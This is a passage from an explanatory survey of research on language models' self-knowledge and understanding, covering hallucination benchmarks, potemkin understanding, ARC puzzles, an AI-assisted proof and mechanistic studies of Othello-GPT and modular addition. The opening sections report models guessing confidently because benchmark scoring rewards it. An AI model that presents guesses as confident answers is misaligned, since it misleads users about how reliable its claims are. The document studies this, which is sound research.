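which is positive only when $p$ is above one half. Kalai and colleagues want developers to change the scoring of the main benchmarks. They expect a few extra tests for invented answers to have little effect while the main benchmarks still reward guessing.

The argument about scoring is convincing about the incentive to guess, but it does not show how much of the guessing in real models comes from that incentive. It also makes a confident wrong answer harder to interpret, because the model may be able to tell that it is guessing, just as a student who fills in every blank on an exam may know which answers are guesses.

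### How often current models guess

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that does penalise wrong answers. It comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, and has 6,000 difficult factual questions on subjects such as law, health and software. Models are prompted to answer only if they are confident, and another model grades their answers. For a question about the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and "I'm not certain" counts as not attempted.

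If $i$ is the number of incorrect answers, $p$ the number of partially correct ones and $a$ the number of questions the model declined, then

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{i + p + a}$$

This hallucination rate leaves out correct answers. Suppose a model gets 600 of 1,000 questions right, 20 partially right and 80 wrong, and declines the other 300. Its hallucination rate is 80 out of the 400 questions it did not get fully right, or 20%, although it gave a wrong answer to only 8% of all the questions.

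In 2025, GPT-5 tied for the highest accuracy, at 39%, but had a hallucination rate of 81%. Claude 4.5 Haiku answered only 16% of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 26%. Rates still varied widely among leading models a year later. Google's Gemini 4 Argon at high effort and Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort had the lowest rates, 4% each, on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an October 2026 version without the questions that had become too easy. The published scores of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at maximum effort imply a rate above 50%.

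A model can have a high rate and still be right most of the time. Claude Fable 5.2 also had the highest accuracy, 79%. Its net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones, was 67, so it must have answered about 12% of all questions incorrectly. That is more than half of the 21% it did not get right.

A low hallucination rate isn't proof of self-knowledge either. A model that could answer 60 questions out of 100 but declines 90 at random would get about six of the remaining ten right and four wrong, giving it a hallucination rate of 4/94, or about 4%. To find out whether a model declines the right questions, we would have to make it answer the ones it declined and count its errors. The benchmark measures how often a model guesses under one instruction, which depends on its willingness to guess as well as its ability to tell when it is guessing.

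### Judging the question or judging oneself

A model that declines a question about an obscure medieval bishop may have detected that it lacks the fact, or it may have estimated that hardly anyone could answer such a question. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) separates confidence, which is a property of one model and its response, from difficulty, which is a property of a question relative to a whole population of solvers. A model that estimates difficulty well can have a respectable AUROC without using any information about its own state.

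Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, tested how well a separate model could predict whether Llama-3-8B would answer a question correctly. They based the predictions on each question's representation in a text model with 22.7 million weights, which contains very little factual knowledge. The AUROC was between 0.67 and 0.83 on six sets of questions. Part of the explanation is that the topic alone helps, since a model may do well in science and badly in history. The question's format also helps, since a guesser has a 50% chance of getting a yes-or-no question right.

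On one set of questions, the outsider scored 0.83 and a classifier that read Llama's activations scored 0.89. When Seo and colleagues tested both on topics absent from the training examples, the outsider fell to 0.58 and the classifier to 0.70. They attribute the remaining difference to Llama's awareness of its own knowledge. But Llama may also represent the questions better than a tiny model does, which could explain some of the difference.

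Another large model is a fairer outsider. Kadavath and colleagues had already tried this with two models, A and B, that had the same design but had learned from different text. On 650 questions that only A answered correctly, A's average P(IK) was 0.46 and B's was 0.41. On 826 questions that only B answered correctly, B's average was 0.48 and A's was 0.41. Question difficulty alone can't explain why each model's average was higher than the other's on the questions that only it answered correctly.

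However, each model had trained on a record of its own successes, and could have learned from it which kinds of question it tends to get right. Kadavath and colleagues therefore also trained both models on the same record. After training on B's record, B predicted B's successes better than A did, with an AUROC of 0.87 against 0.85. After training on A's record, the two models predicted A's successes equally well. These results are weak evidence of self-knowledge.

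Xiao and colleagues found that a model had no advantage in judging itself. They trained Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict from the question alone whether Llama would answer correctly. Llama's predictions were right 77.6% of the time and Qwen's 78.2%. This is weak evidence, because Llama answers about 78% of these questions correctly, so always predicting success would do about as well. Two other results are stronger evidence. When the predictors could also see Llama's answers, Qwen judged them more accurately than Llama did, probably because it could answer more of the questions correctly. A small model also predicted each of eight models' successes better when trained on the records of all eight than when trained only on the record of the model it was predicting.

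*Masked by Consensus* found a small advantage for a model's own activations on factual questions where models disagreed, which fits between these results. The advantage was roughly 0.02 to 0.03 in AUROC. It was hidden on a random sample because the models were right or wrong together on about 80% of factual questions. It was close to zero in the early layers and became reliable between about a quarter and two fifths of the way through the network, which would make sense if it reflects whether the model has retrieved a fact. Mathematics showed no such advantage, perhaps because what makes a problem hard is mostly the same for every model.

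Whatever this signal is, it seems to have little effect on what models say. Moran and Whiting asked 20 models, from Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, whether they could answer each of at least several hundred questions per benchmark. On factual questions, the models mostly agreed about which questions were harder, and differed mainly in how hard a question had to be before they said "no". Moran and Whiting then looked at questions where one model said "yes" and another said "no". If the models knew their own abilities, the one that said "yes" should have done better on those questions. After allowing for differences in overall ability, there was almost no such tendency.

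A single yes or no per question hides the difference between a model that is 55% sure and one that is 95% sure. The models' reasoning about their confidence also contained information that their answers didn't use. On three of the six benchmarks, a simple classifier that looked at surface features of this reasoning predicted success better than the model's own yes or no.

Mathematics was an exception only in pairs where one model reasoned before answering and the other did not. In those pairs, the more confident model tended to do better. When asked whether they could solve a problem, the reasoning models tried to solve it first. Moran and Whiting do not count this as self-knowledge, which they define as judging an ability without using it. That definition seems strict, because people often find out whether they remember a name by trying to recall it. Still, the result is not evidence that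 a model has access to itself that others lack, because anyone who could read its attempt could draw the same conclusion.

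## Do correct answers show that a language model understands a concept?

A model can answer factual questions correctly, and even predict which ones it will get right, without understanding how the facts are connected. Schools use exams to test for that understanding, and developers now give models many of the same exams. An exam has a few dozen questions, while a concept such as a fraction applies to more cases than anyone could ask about. We usually trust a person's score as a sign of understanding anyway, although MIT Technology Review's *Large language models aren't people* notes that some people are just good at taking tests. It is far less clear whether a model's good score reflects understanding, repetition or a statistical trick.

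### Why a few questions are enough for people

In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) explain why exams can test whether people understand a concept, and what would have to be true for the same exams to test this in models. They treat a concept as a set of rules for sorting things. The concept of a haiku, for example, consists of the rules that determine which poems are haikus. "Abraham Lincoln was born in 1809" is a fact rather than a concept because it gives no rule that applies to other cases.

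Let $\mathcal{X}$ be all the strings of text that bear on a concept, including possible definitions and possible examples. An interpretation of the concept is a function

$$f: \mathcal{X} \to \{0, 1\}$$

that gives 1 to every string it counts as valid and 0 to the rest. One interpretation, $f^*$, is correct. The set $\mathcal{F}_h$ contains the interpretations that people can have, which are $f^*$ and all the human misreadings. Exams work because there are few such misreadings and each has predictable effects. Someone who thinks that the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will get every haiku wrong in the same way.

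A keystone is a smallest possible set of strings $S$ that exposes every human misreading:

$$f \in \mathcal{F}_h \;\text{ and }\; f(x) = f^*(x) \text{ for all } x \in S \quad\Longrightarrow\quad f = f^*$$

Suppose people interpret "haiku" in only three ways: as a 5-7-5 poem, as a 5-8-5 poem, or as any poem of three lines. We can then test whether someone understands the word with one question, by showing them a 5-8-5 poem and asking whether it is a haiku. People with either wrong interpretation would say yes, so anyone who says no must have the correct one.

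Suppose we ask the same question of a machine that calls a poem a haiku if it has an even number of letters. If our poem has 61 letters, the machine correctly rejects it, but it will also reject about half of all real haikus. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after Potemkin villages, which were façades with nothing behind them. Each string that such a machine gets wrong is a potemkin.

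A keystone is a valid test for models if the set of interpretations that models can have, $\mathcal{F}_l$, equals the set that humans can have, $\mathcal{F}_h$. It is also valid under the weaker assumption that every misreading a model can have is one a human can have. Without some such assumption, a model could pass the keystone without having the correct interpretation, because the people who designed the exam only tried to rule out human mistakes. Sampling more exam questions doesn't help. A model that gets 95% of a random sample right should get about 95% of similar questions right, but that tells us little about whether it can do a different task, such as writing a haiku.

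### Defining a concept and using it

Mancoridis and colleagues used definitions as keystones because we would trust that a person who can clearly define a haiku knows what one is. They tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. The models' definitions were correct 94.2% of the time.

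Each model then had to classify, generate and edit examples of the concepts. To classify, it judged, for instance, whether two words form a slant rhyme. To generate, it wrote an example under constraints, such as one about friendship that uses dialogue and contains the word "gravity". To edit, it changed examples to make them fit or not fit a concept, for instance by filling in the missing part of a haiku.

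The potemkin rate is the share of these tasks that a model gets wrong when it has defined the concept correctly. Random guessing would get 50% of classification tasks wrong, so Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the classification rates, but not the others, so that a rate of 1 matches random guessing.

| Task | Potemkin rate | Answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Classify | 0.55 | about 27% |
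| Generate | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit | 0.40 | 40% |

In the best-known example from Mancoridis and colleagues, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. When asked to write in that scheme, it produced words that do not rhyme, then seemed to recognise this. According to their paper, no human would give this combination of answers.

A model that makes these errors may have a wrong but stable idea of the concept, like the person who believes in 5-8-5, or it may have no stable idea at all. To find out which, the researchers had nine models produce five examples and five non-examples of each concept, then asked each model in a separate conversation whether each item it had produced was an example. The models contradicted themselves 11% of the time overall. GPT-4o did so 32% of the time, and o3-mini, which was trained to reason before answering, did so less than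 2% of the time. The researchers again doubled the rate to get their score, which they call incoherence, so the overall score was 0.22.

They also automated the search for potemkins. Whenever a model correctly answered a question from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, it had to write five related questions, answer them, and later mark the answers. To catch models that approve everything, it also had to mark versions into which it had put a subtle error. The model's marks differed from the expected marks 31% of the time, which gives a doubled rate of 0.62. In one case, Claude wrote a question about two people, where a great-grandfather of one was the brother of a great-grandfather of the other. It correctly answered that they were third cousins, but then marked this answer wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues count such marking errors too, because a judge who understood the concept would have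 accepted the answer.

They call this figure a lower bound, since a model may also approve its own mistakes. But it is a lower bound on misunderstanding only if every disagreement comes from misunderstanding. They told the model to accept an answer only if the reasoning was also completely correct, so a model that graded strictly could reject a good answer because of an untidy step. The rate would also have risen if a model tried to introduce an error but didn't make the answer wrong enough.

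### What the potemkin rates leave out

People can often define things they can't use. A pupil might recite Pythagoras's theorem, for example, but be unable to work out the length of a ladder. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that students memorise definitions to pass exams. If so, a correct definition doesn't establish understanding even in people, and a model that defines a haiku and then miscounts its syllables may be failing as people do.

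Mancoridis and colleagues anticipated part of this. In a simulation, they widened the keystone so that a model also had to classify several examples correctly before they tested whether it could answer ten more. The wider keystone helped only modestly. This supports their case, although requiring ten right answers is strict. A model that is right 90% of the time, with errors at random, would get all ten right only $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%, of the time.

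The framework has a deeper problem, which is that it treats random errors like these as misunderstanding. An interpretation is correct only if it matches $f^*$ on every string, so a poet who once miscounts the syllables in a line would have misunderstood haikus. Some of the tasks also made slips easy. One asked for a game with three options for each player, a set number of Pareto-optimal outcomes (those where nobody can gain unless someone else loses) and no repeated payoffs. A good student might need several attempts. Gemini 2.0 and Qwen2-VL failed every generation task in game theory, but only 18% and 27% of those on psychological biases.

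For all seven models, psychologists accepted most of the examples of biases the model wrote, but the model disagreed with the psychologists' labels on 31% to 41% of classifications. This is the reverse of what one would expect from a model that can only recite. The models classified posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and the correct answer was the majority view of three psychologists. Informed people could disagree about whether a worried boyfriend shows "naive cynicism". Slant rhymes and sonnets leave less room for such disagreement, but the models still classified 20% to 33% of those examples wrongly.

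The study also had no matched group of people. Mancoridis and colleagues showed selected mistakes that they thought no one who understood the concept would make, but they did not measure how often people who define a concept correctly fail the same tasks. The LessWrong post says people would probably do better than the models. It also says the study inflated its numbers, and includes a table that halves all the rates. Halving is right for classification but wrong for generation and editing, where the true error rate was 40%.

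The argument depends on whether models make the same kinds of mistakes as people, and some evidence suggests that they sometimes do. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) changed one word in everyday problems about cause and effect so that the correct outcome changed, and found that similar changes caused errors in both people and models. In 15 of 22 combinations of topic and question format, one model's answers agreed with individual participants about as well as participants agreed with each other. The study tested everyday reasoning, not sonnets or equilibria, but it makes it harder to assume that a model that gives an inconsistent pair of answers is making a mistake people wouldn't make.

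### Do newer models still contradict themselves?

The models in the 2025 study are now old, and no one has published an exact rerun on the leading models of late 2026. The closest successor, *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026), tested ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 491 concepts drawn from exam and workplace questions. As in the earlier study, each model judged its own output. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models averaged 0.89 at recognising their own valid examples and 0.67 at recognising their own invalid ones. For a yes-or-no question, this means they contradicted themselves about 5% and 16% of the time, respectively.

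Much of the difference from the 2025 results must come from the concepts and the wording of the tasks rather than from progress in the models, because GPT-4o was tested both times. It contradicted itself on about a third of the 2025 examples, but as one of the ten models here, it came close to perfect agreement on several tests. Neither figure is therefore a stable property of a model.

Consistency was also a poor sign of understanding. Mancoridis and Hitzig compared each model's consistency with how often it repeated clinical mistakes that physicians had confirmed. After they allowed for exam performance, the more consistent models repeated more of these mistakes. Much of this link came from one test, which asked a model for a right answer with an incomplete justification and then checked whether the model recognised it as such. Such an answer resembles advice that is broadly right but omits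 a safety warning. The link held only across models; within one model, consistency on a concept did not predict mistakes about it. Mancoridis and Hitzig also could not fully separate consistency from a tendency to say yes. Still, the result fits the framework, since the person who believes a haiku is 5-8-5 is perfectly consistent.

*An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) points out that a coherent model may vary its answers because a question is ambiguous or because it has no preference between the options. The study therefore counted positions as inconsistent only if they could not both be true. By that measure, leading models did well, while models with narrow extra training did very badly.

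More recent models have had trouble with definitions themselves. In *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology*, Ejaz, Peña and Herbold (2026) took 4,618 definitions from an international standard and made a false version of each by deleting a phrase or swapping key words. They expected models to accept the true definitions easily and miss the subtle errors. Instead, most of the five models, which included GPT-5.2, caught the false versions but also rejected many true ones. Claude Opus 4.6 often accepted false definitions even after noticing a problem.

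Ejaz and colleagues see a bias towards rejection rather than real discrimination. Part of it may come from the standard's definition of a hyperparameter as a variable that sets the structure and training of a neural network. Other kinds of machine learning also have hyperparameters, so an expert could reasonably object to the official wording and prefer the "false" version, which doesn't mention neural networks.

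### Changing the task

Another way to test whether a model understands something is to change a familiar task so that remembered answers no longer help. The best-known tests of this kind are the ARC puzzles, which François Chollet introduced in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The organisers keep the puzzles used for official scores secret.

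These scores rose sharply in 2026. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the winning entry in the annual competition on ARC-AGI-2, the second and harder set, solved 91.25% of the secret puzzles, up from 24.03% a year earlier. Because the puzzles are secret, memorized answers can't explain the rise. But the entries are systems built for the contest, and the model is only one part of each. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 87.22 on the public leaderboard. Several agents write and test programs that might capture a puzzle's rule, and another agent inspects and revises the results. A person with pencil and paper may work in the same way, but a solver that can discard bad guesses needs less insight to make each guess.

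ARC-AGI-3 uses less familiar tasks. They are small games without instructions, so the player has to work out both the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September 2026, reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9% when the software preserved its earlier reasoning between moves. On 96% of levels it needed fewer actions than the median person. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, has since scored 100% with its reasoning preserved.

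The gap between 62.7% and 99.9% is a reason to interpret failures cautiously. In July, OpenAI was puzzled when GPT-5.6 Sol, which had already solved open problems in mathematics, did badly on these games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the poor performance to the test software, which discarded the model's reasoning after each move. When its reasoning was kept, GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first. Like confusing answer formats in tests of grammar, such software is an outside obstacle that can make a model appear not to have learned something it did learn.

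A model can score well across many puzzles without reliably applying the rule behind each one. To test for this, *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) introduces 1,600 puzzles about 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "same and different", with ten test grids per puzzle. The best open model tested, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63% of the grids right. It solved at least one grid in 93% of the puzzles, but all ten in only 23%.

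If the model had made independent slips at the same rate on every grid, it would have solved all ten grids in about 1% of the puzzles, since $0.635^{10} \approx 0.01$. So it had the whole rule, or something close to it, much more often than chance would suggest. But on 70% of the puzzles it solved some grids and not others. A partial rule would produce this pattern. If the true rule is to recolour whatever lies inside the box, a model that recolours all red objects will succeed when the only red objects are inside. Slips would also produce it, because a single wrong cell makes an answer wrong. Success on one grid is therefore weak evidence of having the rule. The model did best on puzzles about the centre of a grid, at 83%, and worst on counting, at 33%.

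The eight language models averaged 54% on the older, public puzzles and 31% on new ones about the same concepts. Mondorf and colleagues can't rule out that the old puzzles were in the training text, although the new ones may also be harder. They then trained a tiny network, with about 18 million weights, on 24 examples of each new puzzle. It completely solved 58% of the new puzzles, more than any of the language models. Because it had practised the same rules, its higher score doesn't show that it understands "inside" better than they do. What a correct answer shows about understanding depends on how much the solver has practised the rule.

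People also make mistakes on such puzzles. On 108 newly generated problems in *A2RBench* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro, which is no longer among the strongest models, got 40% right, and people with no time limit got 69%. A test that required ten right answers in a row would fail many people who had grasped the rule.

### Proofs that nobody had found before

The hardest test of unfamiliar material is a problem that no one has solved. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had worked with the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that there was no paper in English. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and several independent checkers confirmed it the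 next day. OpenAI had released a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow in September.

De Toffoli and Duede observe in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that for most of history nobody could prove a new theorem without understanding the ideas that make it true, so a new proof was an excellent keystone for people. Whether it is also one for a model depends on the same condition as before. A computer can check a formal proof without understanding it, so we need to ask whether a model could find one that way too.

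Claude could not have recited the proof, because no proof existed. Nor could it have succeeded by luck, because all 17 million lines had to be valid. Blind search is almost as implausible, even with Lean rejecting mistakes. Lean can confirm that an intermediate result is true but not that it is useful, and endless true results would not help prove the theorem. Something had to select the ones that would. This is good evidence of a capacity that goes well beyond recalling stored answers, and much stronger evidence than any exam score.

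It is less clear what to credit with that capacity. The proof came from a mathematician, a model and a checker working together, and the finished code doesn't show which of them supplied the main ideas, or whether Claude had an overview of the argument or a very good sense of what to try next at each point. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Alpöge said he couldn't produce anything readable anyway, and expected most of the proof to turn out to be unnecessary. A system with no overview might well produce such a text, but so might a system that had one and wasn't asked to tidy up.

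Complaints that these proofs lack understanding are mostly about what people gain from them, not whether models understand anything. Mathematicians hope to learn something from a proof, and Landymore reports that many doubt the usefulness of AI proofs that nobody can fully understand. De Toffoli and Duede's "empty triumph" is likewise a judgment about what people can learn from the result. How much a proof teaches people doesn't show whether the system that found it grasped the ideas, because a system could grasp every idea in a proof that teaches mathematicians nothing, or produce a clear proof without grasping any.

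To test Claude's own understanding of the proof, a researcher could ask for an explanation, but a fluent explanation has the same weakness as a correct definition. A better test would be to weaken one assumption of the theorem and ask Claude, without access to Lean, which intermediate results no longer follow by the given argument. The researcher could then check the answer by running the altered code in Lean and seeing where it fails. Another test would be to ask where the proof breaks down for a function that resembles the one in the Riemann hypothesis but for which the corresponding statement is false. Harold Davenport and Hans Heilbronn described such a function in 1936, and any valid proof must fail somewhere when applied to it. Since textbooks discuss that function, the researcher would need to construct new ones. Replacing the names of the intermediate results with labels like McDermott's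 G0034 would also prevent the model from guessing what a result is for from its name.

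## What would understanding look like inside a language model?

Suppose one network has stored every sum in its training data and another has learned to add. Both give the same answers to those sums, but a researcher should find different things inside them. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, try to say what to look for. They distinguish three kinds of understanding by what the model connects.

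### Concepts, facts and principles

Conceptual understanding connects the different ways one thing can appear. A text can mention the Golden Gate Bridge by name, in another language, or as "the colored bridge in SF", and a photograph can show it. In 2024 Anthropic's researchers found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that was active in all these cases. It reached its highest values only when the bridge itself was the subject, so it was specific to that bridge rather than to bridges or landmarks in general. The model replied "I am the Golden Gate Bridge" when the researchers fixed the feature at ten times its usual maximum and asked the model about its own physical form.

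This feature would not be working as a concept if it responded only to the English name, if it responded to any famous landmark, or if changing it made no difference to the output. The evidence on the last point is weaker than it looks, because such an extreme setting may have effects that the feature never has in ordinary use. Stronger evidence would be that the model could no longer name the orange bridge in San Francisco when the feature was turned off.

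State-of-the-world understanding connects features into facts. In a simple case, weights in a feed-forward layer turn the direction for the bridge into one for "in San Francisco". Facts like this stay fixed after training, but a model may also track a situation that changes as the text goes on. We should reject the claim that it does if its record of the situation doesn't change when the situation does, or if editing that record doesn't change its output.

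A model with principled understanding has replaced memorised cases with a rule that generates them. The rule takes the form of a compact circuit, a group of components that together carry out one computation. The claim that a model has this kind of understanding would fail if the model could not handle new cases, or if it did just as well after researchers removed the circuit.

For all three kinds, it is not enough that a researcher can find information in the activations. The same is true of the truth directions that Ying and colleagues tested.

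### Adding on a circle

The clearest case of a rule replacing stored answers is a single-layer transformer that Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained to add modulo 113 in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. To add modulo 113, you add two numbers from 0 to 112 and subtract 113 if the result is 113 or more. Hours on a clock work the same way with 12, so five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock.

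A network could in principle store all 113 × 113 = 12,769 such sums in a table. Nanda and colleagues trained theirs on a random 30% of them, about 3,830, so a table of the training sums would have no answers for the rest. The network soon got all the training sums right but did badly on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the sums it had never seen rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call such a late jump grokking.

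Nanda and colleagues worked out the network's method from its weights and activations. The network represents each number as a position on a circle where 113 steps make a full turn, so one step is about 3.19 degrees. To add 55 and 71, it combines their angles, 175.2 and 226.2 degrees, to get 401.4 degrees. That is a full turn plus 41.4 degrees, which is the position of 13. Ordinary arithmetic gives the same answer, 126 − 113 = 13, but the network doesn't need a separate step to subtract 113 because a full turn leads back to the same position.

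The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine, and combines two numbers $a$ and $b$ with formulas from school trigonometry:

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb)$$

Here $w$ is the angle of one step. For every possible answer $c$, the network then computes $\cos(w(a+b-c))$, which equals 1 for the right answer and is less than 1 for every other answer.

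A single circle barely separates neighbouring answers, because the cosine is almost flat near its peak. On the circle just described, 13 scores 1 and 14 scores 0.998. The network instead adds up the scores from five circles, where each step goes 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 times as far. The table shows the scores of three possible answers to 55 + 71, with all five circles weighted equally for simplicity.

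| Circle | 13 | 14 | 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.37 | −0.99 |
| 41 | 1 | −0.65 | 0.82 |
| 42 | 1 | −0.69 | 0.99 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.97 | −0.42 |
| Total | 5 | −1.97 | 1.40 |

On the first circle 21 almost ties with 13, but the other circles rule it out.

To test whether the network relies on the cosines found inside it, Nanda and colleagues made two further checks. A weighted sum of the five cosines accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's output scores. Removing the five frequencies from the computation reduced performance to chance, while removing all the others improved it slightly. If the network used a stored table instead, the table's contents should be spread over many frequencies, so removing five would do little harm.

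The researchers repeated these removals at different stages of training. The circular method began to form after about 1,400 passes, but accuracy on new sums stayed low until about 9,400, while the stored answers were still in place. Accuracy rose as the training's penalty on large weights eliminated those answers. So for several thousand passes, a test on new sums would not have detected the method that was already forming.

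Beckmann and Queloz argue that the final network meets the main conditions philosophers have set for explanatory understanding. It relies on true mathematical connections, unites many facts under one rule, and applies the rule to new cases. That seems right, but this understanding is very narrow. The network can't add modulo 12, and it can't explain its method or use it for anything else.

Training can also produce other methods. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites earlier work in which different training settings led to different mechanisms. However, *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found similar trigonometry in a network that produces images of the answers. Large language models contain comparable circuits. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku detects that it is near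 the end of a line by rotating its representation of the number of characters so far relative to its representation of the line's length.

### An Othello board in the activations

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board. A move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. One move can flip discs in several directions, so a list of moves doesn't directly show whose disc is on a square.

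In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves from randomly generated Othello games. The training data didn't include the rules or any image of the board, but the model almost always predicted legal moves. This was true even when the researchers removed every game that began with a particular opening, a quarter of all possible games, and then tested the model on games with that opening.

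Li and colleagues then trained probes to read the state of each square from the activations. Linear probes did badly at telling black, white and empty squares apart, while more powerful probes, which were small networks themselves, had error rates as low as 1.7%. This left some doubt about whether the model represented the board, because a powerful probe might compute the board from traces of the moves. Later that year, Neel Nanda and colleagues removed much of this doubt by finding that the model represents discs as "mine" or "yours" from the point of view of the player to move. With these labels, linear probes could read nearly every square correctly.

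Both groups also edited the board represented in the model's activations. When they flipped a disc, the model predicted moves that were legal on the edited board but not on the real one. Baldwin (2024) made such edits work almost perfectly in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*. Li compares the model to a crow that overhears people calling out their moves and starts calling out legal moves itself. The people find seeds on its perch laid out like the board, and when they rearrange the seeds, the crow's next call fits the new layout.

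The result holds for more than one network. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) tested seven language models on Othello, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and found that all of them learned the layout of the board.

### One model of the board or many local rules?

Researchers disagree about how Othello-GPT works out the state of the board. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a 2024 post by Jennifer Lin and others, concluded that the model probably uses many separate rules that each cover a small part of the board. One rule updates particular squares only when a player moves to A4 and certain neighbouring squares are occupied. Other components track how far the game has progressed and favour moves that are common at that stage, such as edge squares near the end. Lin and colleagues couldn't rule out that the model also has a single general procedure.

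This is compatible with the editing experiments. According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), the model first updates its board and then uses the board to predict legal moves. Local rules could update the board and still produce a single board for predicting moves. In Beckmann and Queloz's terms, the model would have state-of-the-world understanding of the game without principled understanding of how discs flip. A commenter on the 2024 post suggested that a collection of local rules may be close to the best this architecture can do.

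The difference should matter in unusual positions, where a general rule still works but a set of local rules may have gaps. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) found that the probability of an illegal move rose during the game and reached 7.1% at move 58. Gaps in the rules could explain this. Neel Nanda and colleagues had earlier suggested that the model may switch to shortcuts that take less computation near the end, when few options are left. Cao and colleagues also trained linear probes that could tell legal from illegal moves and identify which rule a move broke, but they haven't tested whether the model uses this information.

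The results can depend on which games a model is trained on. Othello-GPT learned from random games, but Li and colleagues also trained a version on championship games. That version's predictions depended on squares far from the move, not only on those that made the move legal. Beckmann and Queloz take this as a sign that the model relates the parts of the board to one another. But in 2024 Keyon Vafa and colleagues found that a championship-trained model did not treat the same board as the same situation. As Cao and colleagues describe it, the model predicted a move after one opening and rejected it after another that led to the same position. When Vafa and colleagues replaced even a small fraction of the model's moves with other legal ones, most of its games became invalid. Li and colleagues' model may instead have used distant squares because expert players have habits that link them, and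 the model learned those habits.

A network trained on a board game can also learn more than rules of thumb. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues found that Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess program, represents good future moves, and that in some positions its choice of the next move depends on these representations.

### Good orbits without the law of gravitation

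In the seventeenth century, Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses, which was enough to predict them accurately. Newton's law of gravitation later explained the ellipses and much else. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) investigated whether a transformer that predicts orbits learns anything like Newton's law. They trained one on 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted the positions of planets in new ones almost perfectly.

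They then tested what the model assumes when it meets new data. Nobody can generalise from a few examples without assuming something about which cases are alike. A Newtonian would assume that two planets with the same masses, relative positions and velocities are alike in every way that matters to their motion. The test, which Vafa and colleagues call an inductive bias probe, looks for such assumptions in the way a model learns. It is easiest to follow for Othello, where the state is simply the board:

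1. The researchers give every board a random label, 0 or 1.
2. They train a copy of the model on 100 lists of moves, each with the label of the board it leads to.
3. They record the labels this copy predicts for other lists of moves.
4. They repeat this with 100 different sets of random labels and compare the predictions.

Since the labels are random, there is no correct label for a new board. But if the model assumes that only the board matters, two lists of moves that lead to the same board should get the same prediction, and lists that lead to different boards should often get different ones. With $\hat m(x)$ for the prediction on input $x$, and $\phi(x)$ for its state, the two scores are

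$$\text{R-IB} = P\big(\hat m(x) = \hat m(x') \mid \phi(x) = \phi(x')\big)$$

$$\text{D-IB} = 1 - P\big(\hat m(x) = \hat m(x') \mid \phi(x) \neq \phi(x')\big)$$

Both measures are necessary, because a model that always predicted 0 would score perfectly on the first and fail the second. Vafa and colleagues rescale them so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

An Othello-trained transformer scored 0.70 and 0.62, while an untrained one of the same design scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning to play hadn't made the model rely more on the state of the board. The trained model was more likely to give two different boards the same label if they allowed the same next moves, which makes sense for a model trained only to predict the next move.

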